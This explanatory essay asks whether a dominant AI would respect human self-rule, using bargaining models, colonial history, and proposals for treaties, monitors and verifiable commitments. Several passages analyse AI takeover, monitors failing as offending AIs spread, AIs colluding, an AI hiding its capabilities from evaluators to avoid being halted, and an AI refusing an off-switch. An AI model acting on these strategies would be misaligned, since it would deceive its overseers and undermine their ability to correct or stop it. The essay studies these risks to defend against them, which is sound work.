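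People gain from moving to a rival AI only if it would take less from them, perhaps because it has little use for zinc. They would have no better option if every AI wanted the same things equally, or if the AIs agreed not to compete for them.

In the next model, a single AI has a monopoly and nobody can leave. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects, meaning a stake in their productivity because it expects to keep taking from them. If the AI takes everything this year, people have less reason to produce next year, and perhaps fewer tools to do it with. It may therefore do better by taking a moderate amount every year, which Thompson calls taxing.

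Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything this year, T the yearly tax it could collect instead, and s what it would get in each later year after a seizure. The AI values next year's income at δ times this year's. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when T is at least S(1 − δ) + δs. Rearranging gives the condition:

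δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by not seizing everything. Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. By taxing, the AI gives up 70 now and gains an extra 25 in every later year. The threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74, so the AI taxes if it values income next year at least 74 per cent as much as the same income this year. The threshold rises quickly as seizure becomes less damaging to later income.

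| Yearly yield after seizure (s), with S = 100 and T = 30 | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 28 | 0.97 |
| 30 or more | None; it always seizes |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can have backup copies and no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose building AIs that care only about the short term, in the hope that they will be less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this because such an AI, if it became powerful anyway, would have more reason than a patient one to seize everything. But a long potential life doesn't guarantee patience, since an AI that expected a newer system to replace it next year might take what it could now.

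In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of future taxes can't restrain it. Thompson adapts this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Suppose ignoring them is worth 40 to the AI and the zinc will be worth 50 when it arrives. The AI pays in advance if it values a later delivery at least 80 per cent (40/50) as much as an immediate one. The humans deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take the little they have.

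Thompson doesn't give the AI the option of forcing people to work, though colonial governments often forced people who wouldn't produce willingly. Refusing to produce probably protects people better when the work needs care and initiative than when a guard can easily supervise it.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But in all four models, humans also produce something the AI wants, and the AI has no easier way to get it.

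### A tax base does not need self-rule

Thompson's monopolist has a reason to keep humans productive, but this is not a reason to let them govern themselves. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people. A patient owner would give them food, education and medical care if that increased what it could take from them over time.

The model includes only one of the five domains of self-rule, taxes. The AI could appoint human rulers, rewrite human laws and assign everyone a job without reducing T. It would have a reason to allow self-rule only if people produced more when they ran their own affairs. Thompson notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own power because subjects invest more when they expect to keep what they make. An AI might get the same effect from secure property rights without letting anyone vote.

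The model also assumes that T is greater than s. Thompson derives s from human production alone, reasoning that people who have lost everything make less zinc. But an AI that seized the mines could also work them with its own machines, and s would then include their output. If that output were 30 or more a year in the example above, seizure would yield more immediately and at least as much in every later year, so the AI's patience would not protect humans.

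Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. He argues in a footnote that even an AI that was better than humans at mining might leave the mining to them and use its computing power for harder problems. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 10 units of zinc or engineering designs worth $100. For each unit of zinc it mines, the AI gives up $10 worth of designs, so it gains by buying zinc from humans at any price below $10 per unit.

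This works while computing is scarce and the AI can't easily make more of it. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that even Noah Smith, an economics writer who defends comparative advantage, allows an exception. If an AI could turn energy into more computing power, it might benefit from starving humans and using their energy for machines. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles. Horses could still pull ploughs, but for most farmers their work was no longer worth the feed and pasture.

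Mohseni's model gives an upper limit on the share of resources humans can secure through exchange. Suppose an AI is fully productive with human help and a fraction θ as productive without it. If it leaves humans a share x of all resources, it keeps 1 − x at full productivity, whereas if it takes everything and loses their help, it gets θ. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will leave humans at most 1 − θ. An AI that would be 90 per cent as productive on its own would leave them at most 10 per cent. Making the AI more capable doesn't change this limit unless it also makes the AI less reliant on human help.

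Humans might be able to live well on a small share of resources. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, a 5 per cent share would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. Exchange could then keep them at that standard until the AI was 95 per cent as productive without them as with them, provided that 5 per cent was also enough to sustain the work the AI relied on. An AI that was just as productive without humans would lose by leaving them any share.

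Competition between AIs for human help can raise the human share only up to the same limit. Even an AI that needs humans badly may give them poor terms. In Mohseni's model, bargaining guarantees the weaker side only what it would have if the talks failed, which could be much less than it had before the stronger side arrived. Awadh's rulers were in this position when the East India Company demanded half their territory.

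### A small share of a very large total

The bargaining model with a cost of rule gives another estimate of what humans could keep. In this example, the AI has a probability p = 0.99 of winning a conflict, and fighting reduces its payoff by c_D = 0.005. If it could govern humans without waste (g = 0), conquest would be worth 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985 to the AI, so humans could keep at most 0.015 of the prize. Of that, 0.01 comes from their chance of winning and 0.005 from the damage they could do. If direct rule would waste 30 per cent of the prize (g = 0.3), humans could keep up to 0.312.

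A share of 1.5 per cent might still be ample. If an AI expanded the world economy to a thousand times its present size, 1.5 per cent of it would be 15 times everything humans produce today. People could lose nearly all of their relative power and still be much richer than they are now.

However, 0.015 is only a ceiling, and the model doesn't guarantee humans any share. The ceiling may also fall as the economy grows. Suppose humans could destroy 5 units of value in a war. That is 0.005 of the total when the total is 1,000 units, but 0.000005 when it is a million, and the share this threat protects is still worth only 5 units. Humans would keep more only if their chance of winning, or the damage they could do, kept up with growth. Mohseni similarly argues that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans but gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to satisfy them.

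Humans also need particular things, such as breathable air, fresh water and farmland. If the AI had little use for these, it would value them at only a tiny share of the total. But if it wanted to cover the land with solar panels and data centres, 1.5 per cent of the total might not include enough farmland to feed everyone.

The answer depends largely on whether the AI's goals are limited. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI whose argument Mohseni discusses, thinks that an AI with no need for humans also has less reason to harm them. An AI that was nearly satisfied with 98 per cent of all resources would gain so little from the last 2 per cent that even a minor conflict could outweigh the gain. Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without touching what they have. But he expects an AI with an open-ended goal to want what humans have too, and it might outbid them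 for land and energy without attacking them. He concedes that AIs may not have such goals.

Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from humans, but might harm them as a side effect of what it was doing. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. But it's hard to see what they would pay with, since an AI that wanted nothing from humans would have no use for their money.

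### Ants, chimpanzees and colonies

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the reason isn't that ants have nothing to offer. They could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing pests off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3. For $5 a day, she thinks, they could probably keep a small cafeteria's floor clean, which is less than it would cost to pay a person to sweep it.

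Humans can kill ants but can't force them to do work such as cleaning a floor. Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants for this work because they can't tell the ants what to do or what they would get for it. An AI could talk to humans, so this obstacle would not apply. Communication can benefit even creatures with no useful skills, since people wouldn't need to poison ants if they could persuade them to leave a house.

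Grace admits that humans may have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer people, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI might eventually do everything humans do. Her critics add that communication doesn't always lead to trade. People can communicate with dogs and horses, but they own them and decide which ones may breed. Slaves could talk to their owners, but that didn't make them free parties to an exchange. Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a huge gap in intelligence rules out trade, but it doesn't show that an AI would trade with humans if it could own them.

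Chimpanzees are a closer comparison for self-rule. In the wild, they settle quarrels and choose leaders without human supervision, but only where people don't want the forest or have decided to protect it. Unlike chimpanzees, humans could negotiate a boundary and notice when the other side crosses it. But noticing wouldn't by itself let them stop the crossing, just as a chimpanzee that understood the boundary of its reserve still couldn't keep loggers out.

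The pessimists' best evidence comes from colonial history, in which both sides were human. British settlers in Australia took Aboriginal land and treated Aboriginal institutions as if they didn't exist. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force and many allies recruited from its discontented subjects. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred men when he captured the Inca emperor, whose empire had been through an epidemic and a civil war. An AI might also begin with few resources and win by exploiting divisions between humans.

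A list of famous conquests is useful for seeing what strong newcomers wanted, but it can't show how often they take over, because it leaves out the weak societies that stronger ones ignored. Settlers in Australia wanted land and brought their own farmers to work it. The Portuguese who sailed to the Indian Ocean in the sixteenth century wanted spices and control of trade. They forced much larger states to grant them ports and monopolies but left most inland rulers in place. The Spanish in the Americas needed people to work in mines and on estates, so they kept many local lords in office to organise the labour, often under brutal conditions.

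An AI that needed people to run its factories would be somewhat like the Spanish or the Portuguese. An AI with its own robots and a use for human land would be more like the settlers in Australia, who had little reason to bargain with the people already living there.

### Which historical restraints would apply

The difficulty of direct rule was the main protection weak states had, but it would probably restrain an AI much less. The Ming struggled to rule Vietnam partly because they had too few reliable officials and too little control outside the towns. An AI could run many copies of itself that spoke every language and had read every land register. Some waste might remain, since people may work badly for a ruler they resent, but g would probably fall as the AI became more capable.

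Even a high g restrains only a ruler that wants to govern its subjects. An AI that wanted land and energy could push people aside without governing them.

Rivals might restrain an AI, although rivalry between powerful states protected weak ones only in some circumstances. A coordinated group of AIs counts by definition as a single dominant AI, so humans would have rivals to turn to only if some powerful AIs stayed independent of one another. One AI might protect humans to stop a rival from taking their factories. But it might instead seize the factories first, much as the Qing tightened their control over Korea. Humans would be safer if, as with Tonga, the rivals agreed to leave Earth's inhabited areas alone, but the AIs would agree only if they didn't want those areas much.

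Being useful to AIs would protect humans while AIs still depended on them. We don't know how long that would last, since new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing. According to Mohseni, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care about other people. This may keep nurses and musicians in work for as long as humans have money to spend, but it gives an AI no reason to leave humans that money.

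Even an AI that expected to be self-sufficient might keep some humans as insurance against a failure it hadn't foreseen. But it would need far fewer than eight billion people for this, and it wouldn't need to let them govern themselves.

Usefulness to an AI also tends to protect particular groups of people rather than humanity as a whole. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controlled an essential input, such as advanced chips, could get good terms, but whether the rest of humanity shared in them would depend on that group. Lake found a similar arrangement in countries where a foreign patron supported a local faction. An AI could probably also get what it wanted by keeping a small human elite in power.

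Legitimacy seems the least likely of these restraints to bind a lone AI. In Lake's account, a dominant state treats each subordinate well partly because the others would stop cooperating if it didn't. An AI that ruled many human communities might face the same pressure, but only if their cooperation was worth something to it. The Manchus had a strategic need for Korea's approval, but an AI would have no such need for human approval. It might still want approval for its own sake, perhaps because its developers trained it to seek it.

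Norms among AIs might also protect human self-government. AIs could develop rules about respecting one another's territory, as European states did in the nineteenth century, but humans would benefit only if the AIs counted them as members of the same society. Humans would have a better claim to membership if they had traded and made contracts with the AIs from the beginning, although the United States expelled the Cherokee from their land despite having signed treaties with them.

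Most of these restraints would therefore be strongest soon after an AI became dominant. As robots replaced human workers, the AI would lose less by mistreating people, and people would have fewer ways to hurt it.

### An AI that values human self-rule

An AI might also leave humans alone because it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare. Once the AI no longer needs humans and has nothing to fear from them, only its care for them can keep them as well off as they were before AI.

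The AI may have to care a great deal about human welfare. Suppose humans need 5 per cent of all resources to reach their old standard of living. If the AI could turn all the resources into 10 units of its own goal, it would have to put a weight of at least 0.44 on human welfare to leave them that much. At 1,000 units, the weight would have to be about 0.99. These figures depend on how we measure the two payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, unless the AI wants only a limited amount or the share humans need shrinks as fast as its capability grows.

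An AI could also care about people's welfare without caring whether they govern themselves. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. But a mother makes nearly all of her baby's decisions. An AI with this attitude might keep everyone safe and healthy while overruling human laws whenever it knew better, which could be most of the time.

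An AI that valued self-rule for its own sake would have to let people make choices it considered mistaken. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, but is unsure what they are, will defer to human control. This would help while the machine was unsure, but a machine that had learned people's preferences very accurately might see less reason to let them decide, even if one of those preferences was to make their own decisions.

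We could add a value that the AI places on human self-rule to the bargaining model. If the AI counted ending self-rule as a loss of 0.20, the most humans could keep in the earlier example would rise from 0.015 to 0.215. But this treats self-rule as something the AI would give up for a large enough gain, and the gains available to it might grow with its abilities. People who respect someone else's freedom don't usually think this way. A decent person who could probably rob a neighbour without getting caught doesn't weigh the proceeds against the risk, because he doesn't consider robbery an option. An AI with that kind of commitment would leave humans self-governing whatever the values of p, c_D and g were, so we can't use estimates of them to judge how likely such an AI is.

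*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* suggests one way to encourage such a commitment.

This 2026 paper draws on Immanuel Kant's idea of perpetual peace, in which sovereign parties recognise one another and build institutions to keep the peace, so that no party has to dominate or surrender. It proposes that humans raise developing AIs somewhat as good parents raise children, by supporting their autonomy and explaining why certain goals matter. The AIs might then agree to such a peace. This is a hope, and no experiment has yet tested it on a system powerful enough to refuse.

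Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a reason to doubt that current methods would produce an AI of this kind. Developers mostly train AI systems to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, but people and other systems adapt to what an AI does. Trivedi and colleagues expect a superintelligence trained this way to be good at solving tasks but poor at cooperating. They want developers to build in human agency from the start.

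One AI that respected human self-rule might not be enough to preserve it. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose that respectful AIs leave humans 5 per cent of the resources they control and the others leave nothing. If monitors catch 40 per cent of the AIs that leave nothing and strip each of a tenth of its resources, those AIs lose 4 per cent on average. They still keep more than the respectful AIs, which gradually become a smaller share of the population. If the monitors catch 60 per cent, the average loss is 6 per cent and the respectful AIs prevail. A settlement that left humans only 1 per cent would survive with much weaker monitoring, so humans might find it easier to keep a modest form of self-rule than a generous one.

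## What could hold the arrangement in place as the AI grows stronger

An AI might agree to let humans govern themselves while it needed their work, then stop needing that work a few years later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask whether AIs and humans could reach a stable agreement while their relative power was changing. He thinks there is a significant chance that they would fight instead, even if both sides acted rationally.

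### Why AIs and humans might fail to agree

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a settlement, as Fearon showed. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute. Humans think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance. Humans then expect a war to leave them with 0.48 of the total (0.6 × 0.8), and the AI expects 0.56. Together they want at least 1.04, more than there is to divide. If they agreed on the odds, their expectations would add up to 0.80, leaving 0.20 to bargain over.

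Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually common between AIs and humans. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of military victory, and no earlier war between humans and AIs exists to learn from. The two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. People who assume that AIs will always be docile would put their own chance of winning close to 1 and see no reason to negotiate. Both sides also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when capabilities are hard to measure.

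Power shifts could also undermine the arrangement, because humans may prefer to fight before an AI becomes much stronger. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which give humans the strongest reason to fight early.

It would be unwise to plan a settlement as if AI capabilities will stay where they are. METR, an AI safety research organisation, studied the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks before writing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes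 that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that company data on real work show much slower progress than benchmark forecasts do. None of this evidence measures anyone's chance of winning a conflict.

Goldstein's last problem is that AIs and humans may lack focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Schelling argued that people form these expectations around obvious stopping places, such as a shoreline or a ban on poison gas.

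Focal points usually need some symmetry. A country spares its enemy's cities partly because its own cities are exposed. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein writes about limiting wars, but the same difficulty would affect a peace settlement, because each side has to recognise what would count as breaking it.

### Bargaining over self-improvement and off-switches

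Some of the terms AIs and humans would most want to negotiate would change who could enforce the deal. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch that humans control.

A side that concedes power in a bargain loses some of the strength it would need to make the other side keep its promises. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the AI offers humans land or money in return for permission to improve itself, which would raise its chance to 0.7. Once it is stronger, it could demand the land or money back, so humans have reason to refuse. The AI has the same reason to refuse humans an off-switch that would cut its chance to 0.3, because they could then reopen every other term by threatening to use the switch.

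Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing even limited self-improvement would still shift some power to the AI. Fearon's work on gradual concessions suggests that if the steps are small enough, humans might accept each one and slowly lose their position without a war. Goldstein would prefer to cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. Developers would then have to give up a practice that, according to METR's evidence, is already speeding up their work.

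His argument is limited to AIs with roughly human-level power. If one side is vastly stronger, he says, strategic models no longer apply, just as they don't apply to a person who steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict. His analysis therefore covers the years before an AI becomes dominant. After that, the prospect of war would do little to restrain the AI, and any settlement would need something else to sustain it.

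### Terms agreed before the AI is dominant

The most natural proposal is to settle the terms while humans can still refuse. Mohseni models this as a choice over two periods. In the first, humans and an AI have an agreement, and humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI. If they do, the agreement continues; otherwise, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger.

For example, suppose the present agreement gives humans 40 and the AI 60. A more capable AI would produce 1,000 but leave humans only 10, so humans halt development. Both sides would have been much better off with a split of 100 for humans and 900 for the AI. The AI would willingly promise humans 100, but once it was stronger it could give them 10 anyway, so they have no reason to believe the promise unless something binds the AI to it.

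Mohseni concludes that people should build whatever will bind the AI while they can still halt its development. If they wait, they will have to negotiate the binding itself from a weaker position. Even a device built early has to hold an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces the device.

Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that a capable AI may gain by hiding its abilities if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable and such AIs are not too common. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators detect concealment 30 per cent of the time. Hiding is then worth 70 on average, so the AI hides unless the loss from hiding exceeds 70. A well-meaning AI that wanted to continue would do the same, so humans couldn't treat concealment as proof of bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

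Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar problem between states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Its leaders could also be replaced, or want different things once they had the power to get them. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help much, because a state that planned to attack would have even more to gain from looking harmless.

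*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint becomes more believable when rivals are unsure that a decisive lead is possible or expect to catch up eventually, because the promise then has to hold only for a while. Humans could not expect to catch up with a dominant AI, so they would need a promise that lasted indefinitely.

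Terms agreed before an AI reaches full strength are unlikely, on their own, to restrain it if it has a lot to gain by breaking them. Many vassals had early terms of this kind. The United States made treaties with Indian nations when it couldn't easily defeat them, and the terms became harsher as it grew stronger. Awadh's treaty of 1801 gave the East India Company a pretext for annexation 55 years later. Orchha's earlier agreement on adopted heirs did protect it from annexation under Governor-General Dalhousie. But the Company's leaders were divided over annexation and had little to gain from taking Orchha, so honouring the agreement was probably easy.

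### Limits that make people more productive

An AI might keep to some terms because people produce more when they trust it, as in Thompson's argument that a ruler can gain by limiting its own power. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if the AI takes no more than 40 per cent, but only 30 if it may take everything. The AI then gets up to 40 units a year by respecting the limit, but at most 30 by ignoring it.

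Ragusa may have benefited from this kind of restraint, since its tribute stayed fixed while its trade went on.

This support weakens as human work becomes less important. If the AI's machines produce 10,000 a year, the extra 10 matters little to it. And if those machines could produce 50 a year with the land and energy that people use, the AI would gain by abolishing the limit and taking both. Mohseni gives a biological parallel. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria for much of their energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after acquiring a pathway that made them unnecessary.

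Legal rights for AIs have the same weakness. As Mohseni describes it, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides would gain from trading repeatedly. They exclude the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans. Mohseni says such rights keep trade going only while the AI gains more from trading than from taking what humans have.

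### Several AIs as guarantors

Humans might not have to enforce the terms if several AIs promised one another to leave people alone. Each AI might agree in order to keep a rival from seizing human land and factories first. If one broke the agreement, the others would have a reason to respond even if they did not care about humans.

The Free City of Cracow had a guarantee like this, and it lasted only as long as the guarantors wanted it to. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made the city a neutral republic under their joint protection. After an uprising there in 1846, the three powers agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France protested, but Cracow remained Austrian.

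A group of AIs could make the same kind of deal at humanity's expense. They might also change gradually. Mohseni's model of competing AIs relies on monitors to penalise any AI that leaves humans nothing. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, fewer of them do their job properly as the offenders spread.

Suppose respectful AIs leave humans 5 per cent of their resources, monitors catch 60 per cent of offenders when all the monitors are reliable, and the penalty is a tenth of an offender's resources. Once offenders make up more than about 17 per cent of the population, monitors catch fewer than half of them. The average penalty then falls below 5 per cent, so offenders keep more than respectful AIs on average and take over. If respectful AIs left humans 1 per cent instead, offenders would have to exceed about 83 per cent of the population to take over. Mohseni recommends choosing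 monitors from outside the AIs they watch, but it's unclear who could do this job once humans couldn't.

Mohseni discusses the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs and humans will both accept a common law, which would let people live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that once humans can't enforce the law, they depend on another AI to do so or on a constraint inside the dominant AI. A law guaranteed by several AIs could therefore survive after humans lost the power to enforce it, but only if no AI became strong enough to ignore the others and enough of them still wanted to uphold it.

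### Assets humans could withhold or destroy

Humans could also try to keep control of something the AI needs, or keep the ability to damage it. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them the share they need only if that share is smaller than the fraction of output it would lose without their help plus the fraction they could destroy.

Suppose humans need 5 per cent of all resources. If the AI would lose 3 per cent of its output without their help, they must also be able to destroy more than 2 per cent of its output to hold the arrangement in place. If it no longer needs their help, they must be able to destroy more than 5 per cent of what it could produce, and the amount they must be able to destroy grows with the AI's economy.

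Ryukyu's access to Chinese trade protected its monarchy only until Japan no longer needed the kingdom for that trade. Vietnam was protected for longer because it could inflict heavy losses on an occupying army, and China couldn't find a way to avoid them.

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which could confiscate them if the state broke its word. For instance, the state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. Humans might similarly keep some of an AI's chips or power stations under their own control. The deposit would have to grow as the AI became richer, or it would soon be too small to matter. The AI might also steal the deposit back. It would have to do this at the same moment it broke the settlement, which is harder than only breaking the settlement, but a dominant AI could probably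 manage it.

Keeping the means to hurt an AI is itself dangerous. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that most writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. A human weapon that could wreck its data centres would give it a reason to do so. Mohseni still wants humans to preserve their ability to impose losses, because it would be their only remaining leverage over an independent AI.

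Humans could reduce the danger by building weapons that work only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest discuss such weapons, which they call active shields, as a way for a strong state to reassure its rivals. An AI that meant to keep the settlement would have less to fear from these weapons, provided it could check that they were defensive. Nobody yet knows how to build a weapon that can distinguish an attack from a false alarm in every situation.

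### Boundaries that make a breach visible

In Fearon's model, a state loses its territory in slices too small to be worth fighting over. A boundary that everyone recognises makes this harder to do unnoticed, because any step across it is an open breach. Schelling gives the example of an island, where the water makes it obvious how far each side may go.

Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that they and humans would have a border to respect. He also adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that states publish price lists for acts of war. Goldstein's list could match each human city with a particular cluster of AI computers, so each side would know what it stood to lose by attacking the other.

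Some parts of self-rule are easier to protect with clear rules than others. People could check whether AI systems were obeying a ban on counting votes. A rule against undue influence on elections would be much harder to apply, because an AI that wrote most of what voters read could deny that its influence was undue. A settlement that relied on clear rules might therefore have to ban some harmless activities along with the harmful ones.

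Vietnam and Song China agreed on a border after two failed Chinese invasions, and later rulers on both sides could tell when an army had crossed it. The Cherokee also had treaty boundaries and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour, but they still lost their land. Vietnam could fight for its border, whereas the Cherokee relied on a federal government that wanted them to leave. Clear boundaries would still help humans notice a breach by a dominant AI, but humans would need something else to stop it.

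### Commitments that others can inspect

Vassals could not inspect an overlord's intentions. Guarantees of good conduct usually came from the vassal, as when King Injo of Korea gave the Manchus two of his sons as hostages. An AI is a computer program, so another party might be able to examine it and predict what it will do.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how two AIs, Alice and Bob, could make such commitments. Each eventually commits to a procedure that decides what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. The procedure can depend on the one the other AI has chosen. Before fully committing, each AI can commit to part of a procedure, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and improving its abilities. The final bargaining starts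 once each knows exactly which procedure the other will follow.

To make a commitment that the other side can verify, an AI first has to constrain its own later conduct, and it may also need to bind any successor to which it hands over decisions. Then it has to show that the constraint is real, for example by letting the other side use interpretability tools, which reveal how a system reaches its decisions. Finally, the evidence has to arrive through a channel the other side trusts, such as a server run by a third party. For simplicity, DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment in the model is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Humans would have trouble securing these conditions with a dominant AI.

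DiGiovanni defines credibility relative to whoever needs to be convinced, so two AIs might convince each other without convincing humans. They could examine each other with tools as advanced as themselves and work through the results at the same speed. Humans would probably need an AI to build the tools or explain the findings, and would then have to trust that AI. Rost's doubts about whether people could oversee a superhuman authority also apply here.

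According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would also need to know that the AI systems they had examined wouldn't break the terms, that nobody had altered those systems since, and that no secret systems existed elsewhere. And they would need assurance that successor systems would keep the commitment. If each generation of AI has a 99 per cent chance of passing the commitment on intact, the chance that it still holds after 50 generations is about 61 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance each time, the figure is about 95 per cent.

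Making a commitment harder to break can also make it harder to correct. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI's commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. If people could rewrite the AI at any time, other AIs would have less reason to rely on its commitments. But if people gave up that power, a badly written settlement might become permanent. Patell and Guest raise a similar worry about permanently locking principles into AI systems.

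Verification helps the weaker side only if the stronger side has made a promise worth verifying. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. A weak state that would surrender everything to avoid a war would do very badly against Alice. If humans were in that position and the AI could predict it, the AI's ability to make credible commitments would mainly make its threats more convincing.

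### An AI that wants to keep its word

An AI might keep a settlement because it cares about keeping promises, even when it could gain by breaking them. This is a narrower value than caring about human welfare. A person can honour a contract with someone he dislikes, and an AI might respect human self-rule because it had agreed to, without any view on whether people governed themselves well.

This narrower value would make the wording of the terms very important. An AI that cared only about their literal meaning might let humans pass their own laws but arrange for every candidate for office to depend on its money. Mohseni similarly shows that an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare is less aligned for the purposes of the bargain than it appears. He also shows that, even if an AI has limited goals and little use for human resources, humans who value the ability to correct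 it can be as well off as before only if it cares enough to accept correction.

The Qianlong emperor's sense of duty to his vassals is a partial parallel, though he gave up on Vietnam's Lê dynasty after his army lost. The Yongle emperor's example is less encouraging, since he ignored his father's instruction not to invade Vietnam. Values can restrain a ruler who has nothing to fear, but only if they are strong enough to outweigh temptation and survive each change of ruler.

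Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. Developers could add respect for human self-rule in the same way and train the AI to follow the document. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend, and some failures might appear only after the AI had more power than it had in any test.

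The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents, so present systems don't reliably stay within the limits people set for them. Even if they always did, that would be weak evidence of how a dominant AI would behave, because people can shut down and retrain present systems.

### Which supports need human strength

Some of these supports make the AI worse off if it breaks the terms, which requires humans to be strong or useful enough to impose that loss. Others depend mainly on what AIs want or how they restrain one another.

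| Support | Closest historical case | Does it need human strength? | After a large power shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early terms | Awadh, Orchha, US treaties with Indian nations | Yes, to enforce them | They hold only if the AI gains by honouring them or wants to |
| Limits that raise output | Ragusa's fixed tribute | Yes, in the form of useful work | They end when the AI has a better use for the resources |
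| Guarantees among AIs | Free City of Cracow | No | They last while the AIs stay independent and willing |
| Assets to withhold or destroy | Ryukyu's trade, Vietnam's resistance | Yes | They shrink relative to the AI's economy, or the AI disables them |
| Clear boundaries | Vietnam's border, Cherokee land | Not to reveal a breach, but to punish one | They still reveal breaches |
| Verified commitments | None | Humans need the ability to inspect, or an inspector they trust | They hold if the AI can't undo them and successors inherit them |
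| Values | Qianlong's duty to his vassals | No, once the AI has them | They hold if they don't change |

Once humans have no strength left, their self-rule is most likely to survive if the AI wants to keep its promise. If the AI has equals, guarantees among them might help, and clear boundaries would make it easier for the AI to comply. Verification could make its promise more reliable, but it wouldn't give a hostile AI a reason to make one.

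Until then, human strength would still be useful for obtaining these more durable supports. While people can halt development, they can refuse to hand over power until they have better evidence about an AI's values. They can also insist on terms for its successors and try to keep separate AIs independent of one another. Mohseni recommends tracking how heavily chip production, electricity generation and other essential work still depend on people, since capability scores alone don't show how long humans will keep this leverage.
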